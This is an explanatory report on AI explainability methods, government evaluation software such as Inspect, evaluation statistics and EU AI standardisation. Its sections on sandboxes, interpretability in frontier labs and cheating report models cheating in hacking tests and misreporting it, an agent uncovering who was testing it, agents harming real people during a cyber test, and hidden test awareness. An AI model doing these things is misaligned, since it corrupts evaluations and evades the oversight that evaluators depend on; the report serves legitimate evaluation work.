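| Insertion, B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

A scores better on both metrics. B might look better to a person, because a head and legs are sensible things to look for in a pedestrian, which makes it the more plausible explanation. A is more faithful, meaning that it more accurately describes what the model responds to.

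The metrics also have weaknesses. A photograph with grey rectangles is unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the detector's score may fall because of the rectangles themselves. Deletion alters an image in much the same way as occlusion, which gives occlusion an advantage over other methods. The areas also only rank explanations, so an assessor who learns that a heat map scored 0.21 still does not know whether that is good enough.

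### CRAFT

A heat map shows which pixels are important, but often not what the model detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard image classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The heat map did not explain the mistake, but CRAFT, a method that came out of DEEL, traced it to the concepts of dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

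CRAFT finds concepts without anyone having to suggest them. The engineer gathers the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, cuts them into crops and records each crop's activations at one layer of the network. The result is a table A with one row per crop and no negative numbers. The program then looks for two much smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product is as close to A as possible:

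minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Each column of W is a concept, stored as a pattern of activations, and U records how much of each concept each crop contains. The activations of one crop might be 0.8 times the "dirt" pattern plus 0.3 times the "ski pants" pattern. Concepts can't cancel each other out, which makes the result easier to read. People name each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it and deciding what they have in common. If the crops have no obvious common feature, the engineer can take the top 10% of them and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer, which often splits the concept into clearer ones.

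A concept that makes sense to a person may still have no effect on the model's decision, so CRAFT estimates importance separately. The program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the altered activations through the rest of the network and records the output Y. It repeats this many times. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other multipliers fixed)] / Var(Y),

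which is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every multiplier except the one for concept i were fixed. If Y were 4M₁ + M₂, with M₁ and M₂ varying independently, the first concept's index would be 16/17, or 94%, and the second's 6%. If concepts interact, each one's index includes the interaction, so the indices can add up to more than 100%.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with human participants, who studied images together with the model's predictions and explanations, and then predicted the model's output on new images. The table shows how often they were right, averaged over three sessions.

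| Task | No explanation | Best heat-map method | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased model | 62% | 82% | 94% |
| Types of leaf | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 60% | 52% |

CRAFT did very well at exposing a bias, but on the leaves task it was barely better than the best heat maps. On the fox task, which was meant to represent complex failures, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. Several CRAFT researchers had also designed the benchmark, but they published the unfavorable result.

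In a separate experiment, 36 machine learning experts and 37 other volunteers were asked to pick the odd one out of five image crops. Splitting concepts into finer ones raised the experts' accuracy from 70% to 75% and the other volunteers' from 61% to 67%, but only the other volunteers' gain was statistically significant. The team also ran deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images, using concepts instead of pixels. Ranking concepts by Sobol index gave better deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by the older gradient-based method.

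The factorisation generally has more than one solution, and the program finds only a local optimum. Two engineers who analyse the same model could therefore get different concepts. An assessor should ask for several runs before relying on any one list.

### Interpreto

Xplique's developers designed it mainly for images. The Toulouse teams built a newer library, Interpreto, for language models (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025). IRT Saint Exupéry and ANITI led the scientific work, and the industrial partners were Renault, its electric-vehicle company Ampère, Thales and the start-up Scienta Lab. France 2030 and the partners funded the project. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in July 2026, among the system demonstrations at its annual meeting.

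Interpreto works with text classification and generation models in the format of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The developers tested it on more than 15 architectures, from BERT, an older model still common in text classification, to Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. The largest model in its public gallery of examples has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

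The library has ten attribution methods. Four (occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol) alter the text and compare the outputs, and the other six use gradients. In one example, a classifier labels a sentence as joyful, and the method attributes this mainly to the word "thrilled". Generated text is harder to explain because each output token (a word or part of a word) is a separate prediction with its own set of scores. A 200-token question with a 500-token answer has 100,000 scores, so the user selects one output token at a time.

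Interpreto offers 15 ways to extract concepts. The simplest treats each neuron as a concept. Others factorise activations much as CRAFT does, including a variant that can handle the negative activations common in language models. Interpreto also supports sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few active features. The library can then list the words or examples that most activate a concept, or have another language model suggest a label for it.

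An attribution takes seconds, but large sparse autoencoders can take hours. In the paper's main example of text generation, the developers used 100 news texts to extract 20 concepts from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took under three minutes on a gaming graphics card. The results are less impressive, because five of the first ten labels, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano wrote, mean almost the same thing (for example, "Entity Names" and "Named Entity Indicators"). Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels are often too vague or too specific and depend heavily on the prompt.

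Interpreto's page on the Python Package Index, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, listed version 0.4.20 in May 2026. An earlier release had no metrics for attributions, but the developers have since added the deletion and insertion metrics. Version 0.4.20 still had no separate metric for whether a concept's label is right, although it could score concept explanations as a whole with ConSim, an automated test of how well an explanation helps predict the model's output.

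There is little evidence of Interpreto's use. The paper cites one industrial case study, on the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways, and three of the study's four authors also worked on the library. The developers checked the software with unit tests and with hand-built models for which they knew the correct explanation. These checks are useful evidence that the code does what it should, but the paper has no experiment like CRAFT's on whether the explanations help anyone understand a model.

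### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

People tend to accept an explanation that matches what they expected. Fel and colleagues describe this confirmation bias as a severe limitation of attribution methods, because a convincing heat map may be wrong. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced parts of a trained network with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat map. Those heat maps looked like explanations of the model but mostly reflected the edges in the image.

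Concepts leave even more room for interpretation because a person or a language model has to name them. Poché and colleagues point out that when a concept makes no sense, the cause could be a bad model, a bad factorisation or a bad label, and there is no established way to tell which. They advise users to apply several methods, compare them with metrics and confirm any finding with further tests.

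This criticism makes a heat map nearly worthless in a safety file as proof that a detector relies on the right features. A heat map can still help an engineer find faults, because it suggests a test. If it highlights the vest, the engineer can photograph people in other clothes and count how many the detector misses. That count is evidence about the detector even if the heat map is unfaithful.

The results on huskies and wolves support this narrower use, since people who saw CRAFT's explanations could predict a biased model's output nearly every time. Poché and colleagues give an invented but realistic example for text, in which a classifier confuses emotions even though the highlighted words look reasonable. The classifier's concepts suggest that it does not separate fear from sadness, and an engineer discovers that two data sources had numbered the emotions differently. Such a fault takes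 a few minutes to confirm once somebody suspects it. The fox experiment suggests that when faults are subtler, explanations may make people less accurate.

### Which methods work on a closed model

The train manufacturer's maintenance assistant runs on a frontier model that the manufacturer can access only through the developer's interface, so most of the tools in the two libraries do not work on it.

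| Method | What it needs | Possible through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Sobol attribution | Outputs for altered inputs | Yes, preferably with scores |
| Deletion and insertion | Outputs for altered inputs | Yes, preferably with scores |
| Saliency, Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods | Gradients | No |
| Feature visualisation | Gradients, and activations to choose a target | No |
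| Testing a concept the user has chosen | Activations and gradients | No |
| CRAFT and Interpreto's concept methods | Activations; measuring importance also needs gradients or runs on altered activations | No |

Occlusion would work on the assistant. The manufacturer could remove each word in turn from a 50-word fault report and see how the score for the chosen fault code changes, which takes 51 calls to the model. If the interface returns no scores, the manufacturer has to estimate them by repeating each call. About 100 repeats give each probability to within 10 percentage points, for a total of 5,100 calls, which is practical for one report but not for every report. Interpreto also works only with models it can load, so somebody would first have to adapt the library to the interface.

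Occlusion shows the manufacturer only which words affect the answer. It does not examine the long chains of reasoning that many current models write before they answer. If removing the word "leak" changes the answer, the manufacturer learns that the word matters, but not what the model inferred from it.

### Interpretability inside frontier labs

Frontier labs can use every method in the table on their own models, but they have become less ambitious about explaining them. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar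 change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Part of the reason is urgency, since developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and this is becoming less dependable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Developers have to look in a model's activations for what it does not write down.

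Tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than full explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain. CRAFT works similarly but compresses activations into a few numbers instead of a paragraph.

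The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. Such cases affect how far anyone should trust the test results, and an outside tester with black-box access would have had great difficulty finding them.

These descriptions have the same problem as heat maps. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code that misleads human readers. The team therefore checked its audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

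For language models, the public libraries mostly adopt methods developed elsewhere. Interpreto's developers took automatic labelling from research at OpenAI and drew partly on Anthropic's work for sparse autoencoders. They have ruled out adding methods that trace circuits, the chains of components behind a particular output. Anthropic has supported an open-source library for circuit tracing. Poché and colleagues make the fair and modest claim that Interpreto's main advantage is having the whole process in one documented package.

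Ideas also move from public institutes to frontier labs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a technique, developed at Anthropic, for reading out the concepts that a model is about to put into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a better version that uses layerwise relevance propagation, an attribution method that researchers in Berlin, some of them at a Fraunhofer institute, published in 2015. Researchers move to companies too, and by September 2026 Thomas Fel had co-written *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a study by the American interpretability company Goodfire on detecting when models cheat at their tasks.

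Methods that need little compute may also work better than they first seemed to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that most neurons in current models are understandable without extra decomposition. If he is right, Interpreto's simplest option would become much more useful, and an institute could skip the compute-intensive training of sparse autoencoders.

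For now, the two kinds of tool serve different users. Interpreto is a reasonable choice for an engineer at Thales who has to explain a text classifier on the company's own computers and needs stable software, documentation and a method that runs in minutes. A lab that audits a frontier model needs to know what the model computes but doesn't include in its output. Anthropic has released code and trained versions of its text-translation tool for popular open-weight models, so a public institute can study those models in the same way. To use the tool on Claude, the institute would need access to Claude's activations.

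## Evaluation software from government institutes

Most evaluations need only black-box access, so the same test can run on closed frontier models and open-weight models. AISI publishes much of the software it uses for this work. In May 2024 it released the central piece, Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations. JJ Allaire created Inspect, and AISI develops it with Meridian Labs, which he founded.

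### One task from prompt to score

A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of problems, each with its correct answer or notes on how to grade an answer. The solver gets an answer from the model, through either a single question or a long session with tools. The scorer marks the answer. Inspect also logs everything that happened.

The tutorial in AISI's *Inspect* uses a hacking exercise called capture the flag, in which the player has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, somewhere on a computer. A run goes as follows:

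1. Inspect starts a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small Linux computer, and copies the exercise's files into it.
2. Inspect sends the model a description of the exercise, instructions to find the flag, and a list of the tools it can use, here a command line and Python.
3. The model replies with a command, for example to list the files. Inspect runs the command in the container and sends back the output.
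4. This exchange continues until the model submits an answer. After a wrong answer the model can try again, up to three attempts in all.
5. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag, and records a pass or a fail.

Inspect then reports the share of exercises that the model passed. The evaluator can open the log and read every message, command and output.

A pass rate depends on the model's tools and limits as well as the model itself. Three attempts give a higher pass rate than one. The tutorial also caps each run at 30 messages, so a model that is one step from the flag at that point fails. Tight limits can make newer models look weaker than they are.

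The scorer in this example is simple because it only has to check whether the answer contains the flag. For answers in ordinary prose, Inspect can use a language model as the grader. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, so an evaluator should normally choose a different model.

### Ready-made tests and safe places to run them

In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of public tests that anyone can run without rewriting them. It began with dozens of tests and now has more than 200, on subjects from programming to general knowledge. Differences in prompting and scoring code are a common cause of conflicting results, and two institutes can avoid them by using the same version of a test.

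Tests of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, are riskier because the model selects which commands to run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes three plugins for isolating those commands. One uses Docker containers for fairly simple set-ups, one uses Kubernetes for larger and more complex ones, and one uses Proxmox to provide full virtual machines for high-risk tests. In each case, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it.

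AISI advises evaluators to decide separately how far to restrict the model's tools, its ability to affect the host computer, and its access to networks. For example, a model being tested on web research needs internet access but may not need to run code.

Sandboxes also leak information. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Blog*, engineers put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite their countermeasures, the agent discovered that AISI was running it, identified one of the human operators and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. Such leaks are a security problem and can also distort test results, because a model that knows a testing institute is running it may behave differently from one that thinks it is in ordinary use. AISI has since made further security changes, following an incident in which agents in a cyber test acted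 against real people and organisations.

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the machinery, which in its experience every serious evaluation team had been building from scratch. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate covers Inspect and the design of tests.
- Isolate covers sandboxes.
- Connect is the link between researchers and the companies whose models they call, where an institute can audit calls and control costs.
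- Run covers researchers' machines, data and computing.
- Scale covers running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

AISI suggests that organisations could use the Playbook to build "their own AISI". A small institute could probably copy much of it, but the code for the Scale layer is of little use without a supercomputer, and software alone doesn't give an institute access to unreleased models.

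### The error in a pass rate

Suppose a model passes 25 of 50 capture-the-flag exercises. If the exercises are independent, the standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error here is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the result is compatible with a true pass rate from 36% to 64%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

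Writing 150 new exercises is slow work, and it is tempting to run the old ones again instead. How much this helps depends on how similar repeated runs of the same task are. With k runs of each task, the formula becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p)/(nk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, ρ is 1 and the repeats add nothing.

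| Design, at a 50% pass rate | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each, ρ = 1 | 500 | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each, ρ = 0.5 | 500 | 5.2 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points |

An evaluator who treats 500 runs of 50 tasks as 500 independent tasks will report a standard error of 2.2 points in every case, which can be a third of the correct value. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those evaluators usually report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a newer estimate, by Messing, that the errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. Buran and Čadek report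 in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple formula predicts, especially with agents.

Two models can be compared more precisely if both attempt the same tasks. With 50 tasks and pass rates near 50%, the difference between two independent pass rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. But if the models get different results on only six of the 50 tasks, three in each direction, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that developers publish question-by-question differences between models, with standard errors, as well as each model's score. An institute that has kept its logs can do this without rerunning the evaluations.

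### Pooling results

Pass rates for parts of a test are much less certain than the overall pass rate. Suppose the 50 exercises cover ten topics with five exercises each, and the model passes half the exercises overall but four of the five in cryptography. With five exercises, the standard error is about 22 percentage points if the true rate is near 50%, so the 80% pass rate in cryptography could easily be luck.

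A hierarchical model uses the other topics to improve the estimate. It works out how much pass rates really vary between topics, then moves each topic's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves it further if the topic has little data. This is called partial pooling. In simplified form,

estimate = w × topic's pass rate + (1 − w) × overall pass rate, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s is the topic's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true pass rates across topics. If τ is 15 points and s is 22, w is about 0.31 and the estimate for cryptography is 59%. Its uncertainty falls from 22 points to about 12.

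*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes AISI's software for fitting such models. The software jointly estimates the overall rate and the variation between topics, and its results account for the uncertainty in both. The team designed it partly for agent tests, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results.

The first example in the HiBayES paper uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers is 78%, mainly because there were five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, with a much wider interval. Averaging the two percentages would give a similar midpoint, as the paper more or less concedes, so the real improvement is the wider interval. A single figure for overall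 ability has to be uncertain when the scores in the two subjects differ so much.

Pooling assumes that the topics are broadly alike. If the model in the earlier example really is exceptional at cryptography, pooling has wrongly lowered its estimate from 80% to 59%. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, so the evaluator should report the raw result alongside the pooled one and, if possible, write more cryptography tasks.

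Luettgau and colleagues also use a doubtful rule, treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. An interval can be wide simply because the evaluator did only a few runs, and almost any result would fit inside it. It is safer to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

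Even so, ignoring the structure of the data is usually worse. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, whose methods are now part of HiBayES, found that simpler methods gave biased estimates and could suggest nonexistent differences between models. It also notes that AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models.

### Stopping early

HiBayES helps evaluators analyse results they already have, while optstop, which AISI released in 2026, determines during an evaluation whether to collect more. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After each batch of results, the software calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true pass rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. It stops the evaluation when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen, such as 5 percentage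 points.

The number of runs this takes depends on the pass rate. By the simple formula, estimating the rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,900 independent runs if the true rate is 50%, but only about 360 if it is 5% or 95%. An evaluator who fixes the number of runs in advance doesn't know which case applies and is likely to choose too many or too few.

As a fallback, optstop also stops once the interval has almost stopped narrowing. This saves money, but the result is less precise than the evaluator asked for, and readers should be told so. The software records the reason for every stop.

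Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten planned runs of each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Its scores differed from the full evaluation's by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. This is good evidence that the discarded runs contained little extra information about those 200 questions, but not that 200 questions were enough, because the full evaluation used the same ones. The tests also used public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, not long agent runs. AISI acknowledges in *Optimal stopping* that designs with fewer planned runs may save less, although each run saved is worth more when runs are expensive.

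Early stopping is riskiest when success is rare. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will show no successes, and an evaluator who stops there may conclude that the model can't do the task. When the estimated pass rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest pass rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. An evaluator looking for a rare and serious capability might still prefer to use the whole budget.

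### Reading the transcripts

The statistics count all failures the same way, even though models fail for different reasons. A refusal to take part, for example, is evidence about a model's safeguards, not its skill. If a model fails 25 of 50 exercises and five of those failures were refusals, it passed 56% of the exercises it attempted, not 50%.

Evaluators have to read the transcripts in the logs to find such cases, and each transcript can run to hundreds of pages. Inspect Scout, another tool from AISI and Meridian Labs, searches thousands of transcripts at once using small programs called scanners. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for attempts to use a tool that isn't available. In the last case, an evaluator may be able to add the missing tool and rerun the test.

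Many scanners use a language model as a judge, and its judgments are sometimes wrong. AISI advises evaluators to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, then check a sample of the scanner's results against human labels. Without that check, evaluators don't know the scanner's error rate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that transcript analysis has helped AISI guard against problems that would have undermined its claims about models.

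AISI released Transect in October 2026 for agent runs too long for anyone to read in full. It places the agent's actions, token use, any sub-agents' work and the judges' labels on a common timeline, with links back to the transcript. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) applies the tool to a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine learning study and write a paper about it. The agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens.

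The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. A grade for the finished paper would not have revealed this. But the timeline covers only one run, and language models assigned the labels for research activities. The built-in labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did. Pilditch and colleagues note that agreement between judges does not make a label correct, and that Transect cannot make up for having too few runs.

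### Who uses the tools

The clearest evidence that Inspect is used comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Mischa Spiegelmock of its technical staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR contributes code to Inspect and has built its own open-source platform on it. The quote comes from AISI's announcement of the Playbook, where criticism was unlikely to appear, but building a platform on Inspect is a serious commitment.

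The best evidence of government use comes from the United States. NIST reports that it worked with Inspect Scout's developers to fit the tool's features to its own uses. AISI says it also helped CAISI and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxing tools. According to AISI, Apollo abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. AISI also mentions other government institutions but doesn't name them.

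More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main program, and outside groups such as Transluce and Fulcrum Research have built tools that work with it. There is less evidence that frontier labs use it, since AISI named none among the users in its announcement. Inspect can run coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which makes it useful for testing the labs' products but doesn't show that the labs use it themselves.

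Shared software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, which is a large benefit for those that lack the resources to develop everything themselves. But a fault in Inspect could affect AISI, METR and Apollo at once, so when they agree about a model, the shared software may be part of the reason.

Dioptra, a free testbed from NIST, measures how attacks degrade a machine learning model. An engineer could use it to corrupt a small share of the railway detector's training images, retrain the detector and count how many more people it misses. This requires control over the model and its training data, so Dioptra suits industrial components much better than closed frontier models.

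Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines ready-made benchmarks with adversarial testing for applications built on language models. It would suit the train manufacturer from the earlier sections, which wants to check its maintenance assistant and doesn't need to build a new hacking test. Inspect is more flexible, but its users need to write Python.

### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined attempted to cheat in its tests of hacking ability. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the label doesn't imply that they meant to deceive anyone.

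The share of runs with a detected cheating attempt, successful or not, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used a language model to find the attempts and expects that it missed some. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training details have a large influence.

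Successful cheating changes what a score means. Return to the model that passed 25 of 50 exercises, and suppose it got four of those flags by cheating. There are at least three defensible scores:

- 50%, if the evaluator counts every flag;
- 42%, if the four runs count as failures;
- 46%, if the evaluator leaves them out and counts 21 passes in 46 runs.

The 42% may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the four tasks without a shortcut if it hadn't found one. The 50% is too high as a measure of the intended skill. Adding more tasks wouldn't settle which figure to use, because it would only shrink the standard error around whichever one the evaluator chose. It is better to publish the number of cheating runs and explain how they were scored.

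Hacking tests add a complication. A model that gets its answer by breaking into the evaluation system has violated the rules but has also shown that it can hack, so the two findings should be recorded separately.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. Models did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI manually reads transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. This is reasonable assurance, but manual review takes a lot of work and depends on reviewers recognising tricks that may be new to them. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem is not confined to AISI's tests.

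### Leaked tests and private ones

A model's training data can also contain the answers to a test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where public benchmarks are available, often with solutions and discussions. The capture-the-flag exercises in Inspect's tutorial, for example, come from picoCTF, a public competition for students, and past players have posted walkthroughs. A model trained on one may reproduce the steps without being able to solve a new exercise of the same difficulty. This can happen unintentionally, but developers can also tune a model towards a well-known test because customers compare the scores.

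When a public institute publishes a test, others can check and reuse it, which is much of the reason Inspect Evals exists, but high scores on the test become harder to interpret. A low score is still informative, at least if the evaluator gave the model suitable tools and enough time.

The usual response is to keep some tests private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July 2026, will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, followed in October. It has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company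 held the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. Accuracy was typically about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. With 600 independent questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so the gap between typical and top models is real, but a difference of a point or two between adjacent models could be chance unless a paired comparison shows otherwise. Scale also found that models answered most questions even when they identified a possible harmful use, and that how often they answered did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit.

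That is useful information about safeguards, but the accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of uplift. A model can answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still be of little help to a beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong.

Testing a closed model through the developer's interface also exposes an institute's private questions, because the institute has to send them to the developer's servers. It doesn't send the correct answers, but a developer that kept the questions could work out answers and train on them. To keep the questions private, the institute needs an agreement that the developer will not retain the prompts, or a way to run the model on computers that the developer doesn't control.

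Keeping a test secret also makes its flaws harder to find, because outsiders can't check it for ambiguous questions or wrong answers. An institute can partly make up for this by having independent experts check the test in confidence and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them. For tests about dangerous chemistry, some old questions may have to stay private.

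## From test methods to standards and certificates

An institute can publish a test, but nobody has to use it, and a buyer can't judge from a pass rate of 46% whether a model is good enough. A standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as running a test or keeping records, and sometimes the result that counts as a pass. In the EU, following certain standards also makes it much easier for a company to show that it has obeyed the law.

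The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices. It states these requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act gives no figure or test. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for supplying these details.

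### From the laboratory to the Official Journal

The test in the railway example counts how many people a detector misses. Such a method would fit naturally in prEN 18281, a standard that JTC 21 is drafting on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision.

A standard has to be more specific than a research paper, because two laboratories that test the same detector should get about the same result. It has to settle whether the detector must find a person half hidden behind a pillar, how far off it may place someone before that counts as a miss, how to pick the images and how to report the uncertainty. This work is tedious and suits bodies like LNE that have run many evaluations and seen what goes wrong.

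European standards that support a law start with a request from the European Commission, which asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. Experts join through their national standards bodies and write a working draft. An engineer from SystemX might propose a test, and a manufacturer's expert might reply that it costs too much. The group revises the text until nobody maintains a serious objection, which standards bodies call consensus even if not everyone agrees.

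The draft then goes out for public enquiry, in which national members vote and collect comments. Stakeholders in a member country can comment without belonging to its standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Members normally then hold a formal vote on the final text, but CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping it for AI standards if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and says that comments from the enquiry will be held for the next version. An error that LNE spots in a formula during the enquiry could therefore still appear in the first published version.

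A published standard gains special legal effect only after the European Commission has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. Systems built to a cited standard are presumed to conform with the Act, though a regulator can still challenge that presumption. Using the standard remains voluntary, but a company that uses its own method has to persuade the regulator that the method is adequate, which may be slow and uncertain.

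### What JTC 21 has finished

JTC 21 has published EN 18286, one of the main standards for high-risk AI. This quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, controls a system over its life and documents what it does. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication in July, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, dates it to October. The dates probably differ because the standard was adopted on 12 July and entered into force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC already calls EN 18286 a harmonised standard, but its announcement doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal, which is required for a presumption of conformity.

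The other main standards were still in development in October 2026. The draft on risk management went to members for enquiry in May, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The table is based mostly on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
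| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | In development |
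| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards, but three of the five it names are technical reports, which give background information and set no requirements.

The original deadline for the standards was April 2025. The Commission later extended it, to August 2025 according to European Parliament Research and to August 2026 according to the Council of the EU. Most of the standards missed both dates.

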